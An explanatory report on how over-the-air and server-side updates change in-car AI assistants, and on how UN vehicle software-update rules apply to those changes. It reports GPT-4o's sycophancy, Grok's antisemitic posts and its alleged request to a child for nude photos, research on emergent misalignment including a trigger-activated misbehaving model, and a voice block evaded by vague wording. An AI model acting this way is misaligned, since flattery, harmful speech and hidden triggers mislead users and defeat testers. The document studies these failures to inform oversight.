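# Governing changes in the behavior of AI assistants delivered by over-the-air update

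## What can change an AI assistant after the car or device is sold?

An AI assistant is a system that people talk to in a car or on a device such as a smart speaker or toy. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies train the model further to hold conversations and issue commands to other software. Older voice controls matched a driver's words against a list of set phrases, whereas a language model accepts almost any wording. This makes it more useful, but it also means that nobody can list in advance everything it will do.

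Long after the sale, a maker can send new software or settings wirelessly to the car or device, which the industry calls an over-the-air (OTA) update. It can also make a server-side change, which alters something on the maker's own computers and installs nothing in the car. Either may produce a behavior change, meaning that the assistant says or does something different in the same situation. Vehicle regulators already have a system for reviewing software updates, so much of the question of how to govern assistants is how many of these changes that system covers.

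### Assistants already on the road

In April 2026 General Motors announced that it would bring Gemini, Google's assistant, to cars that people already owned. According to GM (2026), about four million vehicles in the United States are eligible. They are Cadillacs, Chevrolets, Buicks and GMCs from model year 2022 onward that have Google built-in, a package of Google software that runs on the car's own screen. By the end of July, *GM is building its own in-vehicle AI assistant* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that Gemini was available in millions of GM vehicles. Neither figure shows how many drivers have accepted Gemini or use it.

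GM is also building its own assistant, which will work alongside Gemini rather than replace it (Walford, 2026, *GM to Build It's Own AI in-Dash Assistant*). In April, the company promised it for later in 2026. By 21 October, GM had named it OnStar AI Assistant, after its connected-services subscription, and chosen the 2027 Cadillac Lyriq as the first car to get it. *GM's OnStar AI Assistant Debuts In The 2027 Cadillac Lyriq* (Dnistran) gives the timing only as "the coming months", so the launch could slip into 2027. The GMC Sierra and Chevrolet Silverado are due to get it next.

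Google's software is available in many cars besides GM's. Kim (2026) reported in *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android* that Google built-in comes in more than 100 models from 16 brands. Honda plans to offer Gemini in every model it sells in the United States, according to *Honda, Acura add Google Gemini AI assistant in US models* (Youd, 2026). Kim also counted more than 250 million cars compatible with Android Auto, where Gemini is now widely available. Android Auto runs on the driver's phone and uses the car's screen, so the assistant can change completely without any change to the car's software.

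Tesla put Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, into its cars by OTA update in July 2025. At first Grok could only talk, but an update that December let it set and edit navigation destinations. Bellan (2025), in *GM is bringing Google Gemini-powered AI assistant to cars in 2026*, listed Tesla with Mercedes-Benz, which uses OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Stellantis, which works with the French developer Mistral.

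### From a spoken request to a lamp

Suppose a driver says "turn off the reading light". Car designs differ, but the request usually passes through a similar chain of steps.

A small program in the car listens for a wake phrase, such as "Hey Google", and starts recording when it detects one. Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text, either in the car or on a server. Some newer models process the sound directly and skip this step. A speech recognition error affects every later step, and in a noisy cabin the software could mistake "reading light" for "headlight".

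The assistant's software next assembles the full input for the language model. The driver's five words are only a small part of it. They follow the system prompt, a set of standing written instructions about tone, forbidden topics and when to ask for confirmation. The input also includes a list of the functions that the model may call, each with a short description. The software may add retrieved information, which is text it looks up for the request. Gemini, for example, draws on Google Maps and owner's manuals supplied by carmakers, according to *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter* (Agnihotri, 2026). The software may also add memory, such as preferences stored from earlier conversations, and live data from the car. GM's own assistant will have access to tire pressure, charging status and projected range. The model receives all this as one input, so an edit to any part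 of it can alter the answer.

The model may run on a chip in the car, which works without a signal but limits the model's size, or on a server, which allows a much larger model but needs a connection. Some systems use both and send harder requests to the server. The model returns either a sentence to speak or a structured command, such as `set_light(lamp="reading", state="off")`. It chooses this output by weighing probabilities. If the list of functions contains a reading light, a dome light and an option for all lights, the model will usually pick the reading light, but it isn't guaranteed to. The same request can produce different commands on different days even when the software hasn't changed.

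Filters check both the requests sent to the model and its answers, and block those the operator does not want. A filter can be a second, smaller model or a list of rules. A command that passes goes to the car's own software, which carries it out or rejects it. In Android Automotive, the operating system under Google built-in, the reading lights and the headlights are separate switches, and software needs one permission for interior lights and another for exterior ones. A carmaker can withhold the second permission. It can also add an interlock, a fixed rule outside the language model that blocks an unsafe action whatever command the model issues. For example, an interlock could prevent the assistant from switching off the headlights while the car is moving. A confusion between cabin lights and headlights has already preceded a crash. Last, the assistant speaks a confirmation. Unless the designers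 feed the lamp's actual state back to the model, this confirmation is based only on the command the model issued, and the lamp may have done something else.

### Five kinds of change

A change anywhere along this chain can alter what happens when the driver asks for the reading light. Five kinds of change matter for regulation because they differ in who can make them and how much outsiders can see. The last column of the table describes common practice, which varies between companies.

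| | Change | Who can make it | Anything installed? | Does the owner see a notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An OTA update gives the assistant access to a new vehicle function | The carmaker, often with the supplier of the part | Yes | Usually, as a prompt or release notes |
| 2 | A new model goes into the car | The carmaker or a software supplier, using a developer's model | Yes | Usually of the update, less often of the model |
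| 3 | A new model replaces the old one on the provider's server | The model developer, or the company that chooses which version to use | No | Seldom |
| 4 | Someone edits the system prompt or a filter | Carmaker, supplier or model developer, each for its own layer | Usually not | Rarely |
| 5 | The assistant retrieves or remembers something different | Any of these companies, outside data sources, or the driver | Usually not | Mainly when a new source needs consent |

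**(1) A new vehicle function.** Vehicle function access is the assistant's ability to operate parts of the car. Perez reports in *GM Is Turning OnStar Into An AI Assistant For Your Car* that an OTA update will bring the Lyriq the OnStar AI Assistant, which can turn on the dome lights and open the electronic glove box and the charge port. Anna Santos, who manages the product, gave as a possible feature a "kids setting" that would adjust music, seats, heating and door locks together. She also said there is a limit to what a general-purpose assistant like Gemini, "sitting at the top level of the vehicle," can do. The same rate of error matters much more when the assistant can work the door locks than when it only answers questions about the glove box.

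Updates can remove an assistant as well as add one. Update 654.50, sent to 2024 and 2025 Lyriqs, removes Amazon's Alexa and leaves Google Assistant in place, according to GM's release notes. Owners can usually find out about an installed update, though not always easily. In this case, the notes mention the removal in a list with fixes for Bluetooth and the center display.

**(2) A new model in the car.** The update replaces the model that chooses among the assistant's functions, but the list of functions stays the same. The developer trains the model, and the carmaker or a supplier fits it to the car's chip and sends it out. Because the file has to be sent to every vehicle, it has a version number, and an engineer can compare a car that has the update with one that doesn't. The release notes may still contain little more than "improvements to voice control". Running models on board is already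 practical for narrower jobs. For example, Google says that its lane guidance, which analyzes the road through the front camera, will work entirely in the car.

**(3) A new model on the server.** This can affect the driver in the same way as a new model in the car, but it leaves no file to inspect afterwards. Gemini first reached some Android Auto users through a server-side deployment that did not depend on any particular software version, according to PhoneArena's *Gemini finally comes to Android Auto, bringing smarter AI to your car*. GM advertises that Gemini "keeps getting smarter over time", and such improvement normally means that the provider replaces or retrains models where the customer can't see it.

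A new model can be better on average but worse at some tasks. Suppose an old model picks the wrong lamp once in 10,000 requests, and its successor, though better at conversation, does so once in 1,000. If four million cars each receive one such request a day, the number of errors rises from 400 to 4,000 a day, but hardly any driver would notice the difference.

**(4) An edited system prompt or filter.** This is the easiest change to make. Suppose the system prompt includes an instruction to ask which light the driver means whenever there is doubt, and someone deletes it because customers find the question annoying. The model and the car are unchanged, but the assistant now guesses. An edit like this takes minutes, and if it is made on a server, it can reach every car at once. Several companies may be able to make such edits, since the developer may have its own instructions and filters beneath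 the carmaker's, and neither company necessarily sees the other's. Changes to standing instructions led to the Grok incidents of 2025.

**(5) Different retrieval or memory.** When a carmaker corrects the owner's manual page on the trunk, the assistant's advice about the trunk changes too. If a driver says that "the reading light" means all the cabin lights and the system stores this, that car will respond differently from an otherwise identical one, though no company decided on that particular change. Companies are also giving assistants access to more personal data. In October 2026 Google brought Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use a user's information from other Google services, to Android Auto. *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that cars with Google built-in would follow in the coming months. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra,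 has said that the OnStar assistant is meant to learn the driver's preferences and adapt to them.

The same five kinds of change occur in home devices. For example, a smart speaker gaining control of a front-door lock is a change of the first kind.

Actual rollouts mix these kinds of change, as GM's Gemini deployment does. GM calls it an OTA update, but GM TechLink's *Gemini OTA Update for Google built-in*, written for dealers' technicians, describes something closer to a phone app update. The car's infotainment system must run Android 11 or higher, so cars on an earlier version need a software update first. Google then adds customers' accounts to the rollout in stages, on a schedule that "is not determined by GM". Once an account is added, the Google Play Store updates the Google Assistant app in the background, and an opt-in screen appears the next time the driver starts the car. GM tells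 technicians not to accept on a customer's behalf. Owners who accept can switch back to Google Assistant later in the settings.

That notice is fairly generous by industry standards, but it covers only the move from Google Assistant to Gemini. GM TechLink describes no further consent when Google changes Gemini itself. Gemini also needs a live OnStar connection, which suggests that much of the processing happens on servers, where changes of the third and fourth kinds need no installation. Because the rollout goes by account, two identical Chevrolets at the same dealership can have different assistants on the same day, for reasons the carmaker does not control.

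### How a car gets permission to be on the road

Most large car markets use one of two systems to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough to sell, and each leaves the regulator in a different position when the software changes later.

Type approval is a government authority's certification, before sale, that a vehicle model meets set requirements. Many countries use it, including Japan and the members of the European Union, and their requirements are based largely on shared United Nations regulations. The manufacturer submits technical documents and sample vehicles or parts. A testing body checks them against the separate regulations for lighting, braking, steering and so on, and the authority issues an approval if they pass. The approval covers every car built to that description, so the manufacturer must also show that its factory keeps producing cars that match. If the manufacturer later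 alters something the approval covers, it must return to the authority, which may extend the approval or require new tests. The authority can therefore compare a changed car with the description it has on file.

Under self-certification, the system used in the United States, the manufacturer labels each car as meeting the federal safety standards in force when it was built, and no official approves the model beforehand. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, later buys and tests cars, investigates complaints, and can order a recall over a safety defect even if the car meets every written standard. Companies can therefore release new features quickly, but the agency may first learn of a bad change from the people affected by it. Both systems have detailed requirements for headlights but almost none for reading lights.

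## What can go wrong when an assistant's behavior changes?

Predicting the side effects of a change is much harder with a language model than with ordinary car software, where an engineer who edits the code for the wipers can usually name the other functions that the edit might affect. A language model's behavior comes from its parameters, billions of numbers that developers set through training, and no separate group of them handles each task. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, adjusts numbers that the model also uses for unrelated requests. Changing the system prompt affects requests just as broadly, since a sentence added to settle one complaint goes into every conversation.

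The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to the size of its effect. OpenAI and xAI each learned this in 2025 from a product already in public use, and researchers have since run experiments on how large the effect can be.

### A model that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that pursue human approval, often through flattery or excessive agreement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

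OpenAI had changed its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it, and the model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal has. The April update combined several adjustments involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, one of which added a reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each adjustment had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

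Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of skills and behavior. The company's safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Their approval was weak reassurance because the model's fault was being too eager to please. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

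The rollout of the new model had begun on Thursday, 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI reduced it by editing the system prompt. On Monday it started to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours and ended the problem. OpenAI made all these changes on its servers, without any user installing anything. A carmaker whose assistant runs on a developer's server would depend on that developer to notice such a problem, and probably to fix it.

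OpenAI did not announce the update to users because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information about them. It has since promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence is its testers' judgment.

### Old instructions that came back

Grok, the xAI assistant that Tesla put in its cars, also answers posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. In July 2025 it began posting antisemitic remarks there. Carscoops reported that when Grok was asked which historical figure would best deal with certain hateful posts, it named Hitler.

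xAI traced the failure to an update on 7 July, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the update changed "an upstream code path", meaning software that runs before the language model does. The change unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions, ones that developers had marked as out of use, and these affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI also said that the update made Grok draw on existing posts even when they contained extremist views. The faulty code was live for 16 hours. The language model itself, xAI insisted, had nothing to do with it.

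Other evidence makes this account look incomplete. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) found that over the 4 July weekend xAI had edited its published instructions for Grok, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Musk gave two further explanations. On 9 July he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post that Maginative (2025) reproduced, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The explanations can all be partly true, because a model that has absorbed hateful text may behave well under one set of instructions and badly under another. But outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

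xAI removed the old code, reorganized the system and said that it would publish the new system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Publication helps outsiders to notice a deliberate edit like the one of 4 July. It would do less against the failure that xAI described, in which instructions entered through other software. To catch that, someone has to record the full input that the model actually receives.

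Tesla began including Grok in new cars on 12 July, days after the posts. xAI's explanation concerns the bot on X, which the company had disabled before the launch in cars, so there is no sign that the faulty instructions reached a driver. A carmaker would still have had reason to worry, because two products that share a name and a model may use different code around it, so a test of one can miss a fault in the other.

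### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

Both companies were changing products in a hurry, and neither tested one change at a time in public. Cause and effect are easier to see in laboratory research on emergent misalignment. "Misalignment" here means behavior that departs from what developers and users want, such as harmful advice in reply to an innocent question. It is "emergent" when it appears far outside the subject of the training.

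In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code, and the answer contained a security hole that it didn't mention. The tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. The researchers also asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers for harm. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

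Three comparisons help narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not go wrong in this way, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not either, which suggests that the effect is different from a loss of caution. In the most telling comparison, the insecure code stayed the same but the user openly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class, and the broad misbehavior did not appear. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the training examples matters more than their content.

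They also built a version that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. A tester who never used the trigger would find nothing wrong.

No carmaker would train an assistant on thousands of deliberately harmful answers, but one might train it on mistaken answers. Betley and colleagues' review of later work includes experiments by Wang and colleagues, who got the same effect from incorrect advice in several fields, including car maintenance. A large share of the examples had to be bad, at least 75% in the insecure-code case. Betley and colleagues also caution that their questions may not predict harm in practice.

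*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to ordinary practice, because the training data contained nothing objectionable. Advice that is right in one setting can be wrong in another. For example, a scientist should keep research data so that others can check the results, but an app developer should not keep users' private data by default. The researchers wrote 1,000 training examples for each of three subjects, all appropriate in their own setting, and fine-tuned four small open models on them. They then asked the models 1,000 questions from a related setting in which the same behavior would be wrong.

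| What the training examples showed | What the test questions concerned | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing animals by sex for breeding | Fair treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping or sharing research data and open-source code | Users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

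On the eight questions from the original experiment, the same models scored 2% or less. A company that relied on this general test would have released them. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to training did not reliably help, but adding examples from the affected setting did.

Something similar could happen in a car. Suppose a supplier trains an assistant on thousands of conversations in parked cars, where it should carry out every request about lights and doors at once. Each example is correct, but the assistant may then act just as promptly at highway speed. Nobody has published this experiment, and Bakman and colleagues chose subjects in which they expected trouble, so their percentages don't estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong. They do show that a company can't clear an update by reading its training data.

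Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is a natural way to fit an assistant onto a car's chip. A model can pick up misbehavior from another model's output even when that output looks unrelated to the misbehavior. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it generate number sequences, and removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned.

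Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced this misalignment in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, by training it on risky financial advice, and then tried to undo it with sound advice. Only 40 examples of sound advice greatly reduced the bad answers, but the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, most of this rapid recovery disappeared. Further risky training could also misalign the model again. If a company repairs a faulty assistant with a quick round of retraining, an early improvement may not last.

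Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the popular idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They found that the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when the test prompt was closer to the training examples in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The effect fell by 52.5% on average when the team rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same. If these results hold up, developers could identify before training which prompts most need testing afterwards.

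The broadest comparison so far dates from November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They report each shift as a share of the room that a model had to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

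If a model discriminates in 10% of answers before training and 28% afterwards, the shift is the increase divided by the largest possible increase, 0.18 / 0.90, or 0.20. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models shifted least, whereas Betley and colleagues found the effect clearest in the most recent models they tested. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero shift may have a technical cause, since the training method altered only part of the model's unusual design. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once.

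Their warning about tests is better supported. Averaged over the eight models, the insecure-code dataset scored 0.00 on the original eight questions, yet discrimination shifted by 0.18. A dataset of bad mathematics answers also scored 0.00, while deception shifted by 0.31. A single score can look reassuring even when a particular behavior has changed, and that behavior may be the one that matters in a car.

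### Wrong actions: the headlights of the Lynk & Co Z20

On the night of 25 February 2026, someone in a Lynk & Co Z20, a Chinese electric SUV, asked the car to turn off the reading light, and the headlights went out too. Attempts to switch them back on failed, and the car hit a highway guardrail, according to Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026). Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that no one was hurt. It also reported that the system had turned off all the interior and exterior lights, then did not respond to several attempts to wake it by voice. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 meters every second, so it can travel a long way without lights during even a short exchange with an assistant.

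There is good evidence that a Lynk & Co Z20 lost its headlights while moving and crashed. Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, cites dashcam video of the crash and a public statement by Mu Jun, a Lynk & Co sales executive, who confirmed that a voice command had mistakenly switched off the headlights. Most accounts say the driver gave the command, but Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) attributes it to a passenger. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* treats the link between the lost headlights and the crash as an allegation.

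None of these sources shows that an update caused the fault or that a language model interpreted the command. Owners told Gasgoo that they had noticed the fault long before the crash, and some had found that holding the high-beam lever forced the lights back on. The Z20 case is therefore evidence of a hazard and a remedy, but not of a harmful update.

The voice system connected the request to the wrong lamps, and no later check stopped the command. Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, described the failure to Global Times as a problem of voice recognition and control logic. The missing check is the more serious fault, because voice systems will inevitably misunderstand some requests. Owners of other models from the same brand found that their cars would not turn off the lights by voice while in Drive.

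Ismail recounts that owners of other electric models found that the assistant mostly rejected direct requests to turn off the headlights, but that vague requests about "all" the lights sometimes worked. One would expect this if the block applies to certain phrases. A rule that checks the final command to the headlights, however the request is worded, is much harder to get around.

Lynk & Co's remedy was of this second kind. Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026) reported that by the evening of 26 February the company had sent out an OTA update that let drivers turn off the headlights only by hand while the car was moving. The assistant may still confuse two lamps, but that should no longer turn off a moving car's headlights. The update was itself a good behavior change, and it shows how quickly a company can change how a safety-related control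 works in cars it has already sold. A day leaves little time for testing, and a hurried update that accidentally removed such a rule could reach cars just as fast. Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) reported that experts wanted physical backups for safety-related controls. These would protect drivers against a bad update as well as a misheard word.

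### Harmful words: Grok and a family in Toronto

An assistant with no control over the car can still do harm through what it says. In October 2025 Farah Nasser, a former journalist in Toronto, said that Grok had asked her 12-year-old son to send nude pictures while he was talking to it about soccer in the family's Tesla. Her daughter and a friend, both 10, were also in the car, according to Daily Hive (2025). Tesla had installed Grok automatically in some Canadian cars that month, so families like hers got the assistant after they had bought the car.

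Nasser told the broadcaster CBC that the "not safe for work" mode was off, but so was the kids mode, according to MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes*. Her son had picked a persona named Gork. The menu described it only as a "lazy male", and Nasser said that a label such as "R-rated" would have kept him from choosing it, according to AutoGuide's *Tesla’s Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids*. According to xAI's policy, Grok is not directed at children under 13, but in a family car the person talking to the assistant is often not the one who accepted the terms.

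The remark remains an allegation, as CBC could not verify the conversation. Tesla did not reply to its questions, and xAI sent what appeared to be an automatic message that read "Legacy media lies." The OECD incident database entry *Tesla Grok AI Chatbot Solicits Nudes from 12-Year-Old in Toronto* states that the chatbot directly caused harm, but an AI system wrote that text from press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence. A log of the conversation, with the model version and the instructions in force that day, could show whether the chatbot made the remark and, if so, whether the persona's instructions led to it or the model produced it despite them.

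Bad advice is less shocking but possibly more common. Suppose a driver sees an oil-pressure warning and says, "It's probably fine to drive home, isn't it?" An assistant with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in GPT-4o might agree. Limiting which vehicle functions the assistant can control doesn't protect against this, because the driver carries out the action.

### Distraction

Even a correct and harmless answer takes some of the driver's attention. David Strayer and colleagues measured this kind of distraction in a 2015 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. They had 257 people drive ten new car models while making calls and changing the music by voice, and measured how quickly the drivers noticed a small signal light. Some drivers' attention remained impaired for up to 27 seconds after they finished a task.

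The systems differed widely in how much they distracted drivers. On a scale from 1 (driving with no other task) to 5 (driving while solving a demanding memory and arithmetic test), the best system scored 2.4 and the worst 4.6. The drivers were doing similar tasks, so much of the difference probably came from the systems' design, such as how many steps they required and how often they misrecognized speech. Software controls both, so an update can make a car more or less distracting without any change to the screen or microphone.

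These systems relied on fixed commands and menus, so the figures don't transfer directly to assistants built on language models. Those assistants might reduce the load, because drivers can ask in ordinary words instead of remembering commands. They might also increase it by inviting long conversations, which few people had with the voice controls of 2015. Small edits could change the load too. If a company changes the system prompt so that the assistant ends each answer with a friendly question, every exchange gets longer. In an A/B test, the extra conversation could look like a success, since people would be using the assistant more. To find out whether the edit increased the load, the company would have to measure drivers' reactions on the road or in a simulator before and after the change.

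## How do UN vehicle rules review a software update?

The shared UN regulations used in type approval are based on a treaty, the 1958 Agreement, and published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Since January 2021 they have included UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which covers software updates. It applies to cars, trucks, trailers and farm vehicles that permit updates, whether the software arrives wirelessly or through a cable in a workshop.

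Regulation No. 156 governs the carmaker's procedure for updating software, while other UN regulations limit how a car's steering or headlights may behave. An approval authority audits the company's general process for handling updates. The company then assesses each update itself and returns to the authority when an update changes something the authority approved. The system therefore depends on the company judging its own updates correctly, and on records that let the authority check those judgments later.

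### The audit of the carmaker

A carmaker needs a software update management system (SUMS), a documented set of company procedures for updates, before it can get a vehicle approved under the regulation. The carmaker sends the authority a description of these procedures and a signed declaration that they "are installed and will be maintained". The authority, or a technical service (a testing body it appoints), then examines whether the procedures work.

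Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, reviews the company's management system and interviews the people involved. This is unusual in vehicle regulation, where a testing body typically measures a part against a limit. The agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* notes the difference and names an industry standard, ISO 24089, as the closest match to the regulation.

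Under paragraph 7.1 of Regulation No. 156, the carmaker must show that it can do the following, among other things:

- identify every software version in a type-approved system, from the original onward
- find out which other systems depend on the one it is updating
- pick out the cars that should get an update, and check it against each car's last known hardware and software
- protect updates against tampering
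- make sure that an OTA update will not affect safety if it installs while someone is driving
- hold back an update that needs skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, until a skilled person is present or in control

The carmaker's methods for testing its software must also be "appropriate". The regulation does not define the word, so the auditors have to judge how much testing is enough.

A company that passes receives a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority can check again at any time and withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements. The company must report any change to its procedures that affects the certificate. If the certificate expires, existing vehicle approvals remain valid, but the company cannot apply for new ones without it.

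The carmaker next applies for approval of a particular vehicle type. It submits a sample car, and the authority or technical service tests whether the company has implemented its documented measures in that car. The application describes how updates will install safely and securely, how the car protects its software identifiers and how users will hear about updates. It doesn't describe future updates, which may not exist yet.

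### Assessing an update to steering assistance

Suppose that a certified carmaker sells a car with lane-keeping assistance, which steers gently to hold the car in its lane. UN Regulation No. 79 covers steering equipment. The approval documents record that the assistance works up to a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², and the carmaker wants to raise this to 2.5 m/s² by OTA update. The tightest bend that the system can follow has a radius of

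r = v² / a

where v is the car's speed and a the sideways acceleration. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, the update reduces that radius from about 390 meters to about 310 meters. Drivers would get help on more roads, but the steering would also apply more force at speed.

The regulation defines a software update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version", including a change to configuration parameters, so changing even one number in a settings file counts. The word "package" is hard to apply to an assistant that runs on a server. The carmaker's procedures must cover three assessments, each of which compares the updated car with something different.

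| Paragraph | What the carmaker assesses | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1.1.8 | Whether the update affects a type-approved system, including any parameter that defines the system or that served as a basis for its approval | The approved system |
| 7.1.1.9 | Whether the update adds, alters or enables functions that were absent or disabled at approval, or alters or disables other functions or parameters defined in legislation | The vehicle at type approval |
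| 7.1.1.10 | Whether the update affects any other system needed for safe and continued operation, or adds or alters functionality | The vehicle at registration |

Under 7.1.1.8, the steering update clearly affects a type-approved system, because it changes a value on which the approval rests.

Paragraph 7.1.1.9 includes more specific checks on whether entries in the approval file need to change, whether the old test results still cover the car, and whether the modified function affects the approval. Here the entry for sideways acceleration is out of date and the original tests went no higher than 2 m/s², so the existing approval doesn't cover the updated car.

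Paragraph 7.1.1.10 extends to systems outside type approval. The engineers would ask, for example, whether stronger steering could disturb the car's stability control, though that system has its own approval and so also falls under 7.1.1.8. Registration is a useful second baseline because two cars of one approved type can leave the factory a year apart with different software. "Functionality" is broad, and a new ability to open the glove box by voice would presumably count. But the paragraph only requires the carmaker to assess, identify and record such changes, so an update that adds a function without affecting any approval can be recorded in the carmaker's files without any further step.

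### What the carmaker records

The carmaker must document every update for the vehicle type, even those that don't affect anything covered by type approval. Paragraph 7.1.2.5 lists nine items that this documentation must include. For the steering update, the entries might read as follows.

| Required item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| (a) Purpose | Lane keeping in tighter bends |
| (b) Systems or functions that the update may affect | Lane keeping, stability control |
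| (c) Which of these are type-approved | Both |
| (d) Whether it affects how they meet their requirements | Lane keeping: yes, new tests needed. Stability control: no effect found |
| (e) Whether it affects a type approval parameter | Yes, maximum sideways acceleration rises from 2 to 2.5 m/s² |
| (f) Whether the carmaker sought approval | Yes, an extension of the steering approval |
| (g) How and under what conditions it may install | OTA, with the car parked and enough charge in the battery |
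| (h) Confirmation that the update will proceed safely and securely | Confirmed |
| (i) Confirmation that it passed verification and validation | Confirmed |

Items (d) to (f) are the most useful to an authority because they show whether the carmaker found that the update affected an approval and what it did in response. Item (i) is weaker because it requires confirmation that the update passed its tests, but not the results, so an auditor who doubts the entry has to ask for the evidence.

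The carmaker also documents how the relevant approved systems are configured before and after the update, and lists the target vehicles. The compatibility check should exclude any cars with an older steering motor that cannot produce the extra force.

A separate register links software to approvals through the RXSWIN, an identifier that the carmaker defines for the software relevant to a vehicle's approval under one UN regulation. The X stands for the regulation's number, so GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rulemaking documents, writes the steering identifier as "RX79SWIN". For each RXSWIN, the register lists all the relevant software before and after an update, with version numbers and integrity data. The integrity data might be a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file almost certainly changes the hash. A hash can confirm that two cars have the same software,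 but it doesn't show how that software behaves.

The RXSWIN changes only when modified software leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. The steering update leads to one of these, so the cars that install it need a new RXSWIN. If the next update only corrected how the steering computer stores fault codes for mechanics, the version number and hash in the register would change, but the RXSWIN would stay the same. An unchanged RXSWIN therefore means that the approval is the same, even if the software has changed.

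Anyone with suitable equipment can read the RXSWIN through the OBD port, the standard socket mechanics use for diagnosis. In the original version of the regulation, carmakers could instead declare the software versions to the authority and make them readable at the port. The carmaker must be able to provide the register and the list of target vehicles for approvals, recalls, market surveillance and periodic inspections. An inspector could then check the steering identifier in a ten-year-old car against the one the carmaker registered.

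### Who decides whether the approval needs an extension

In the EU, the carmaker decides whether an update changes anything in the approval file, and the authority decides what follows if it does. Article 33 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) requires the manufacturer to inform the authority "without delay" of any change to the recorded particulars. The authority then has three options:

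- A revision updates the documents. The authority chooses it when the vehicle still complies and no test needs repeating.
- An extension updates the approval certificate. One is necessary when compliance needs further inspections or tests, when information on the certificate changes, or when new legal requirements start to apply to the vehicle type.
- A new type approval is necessary when the changes go beyond what an extension can cover.

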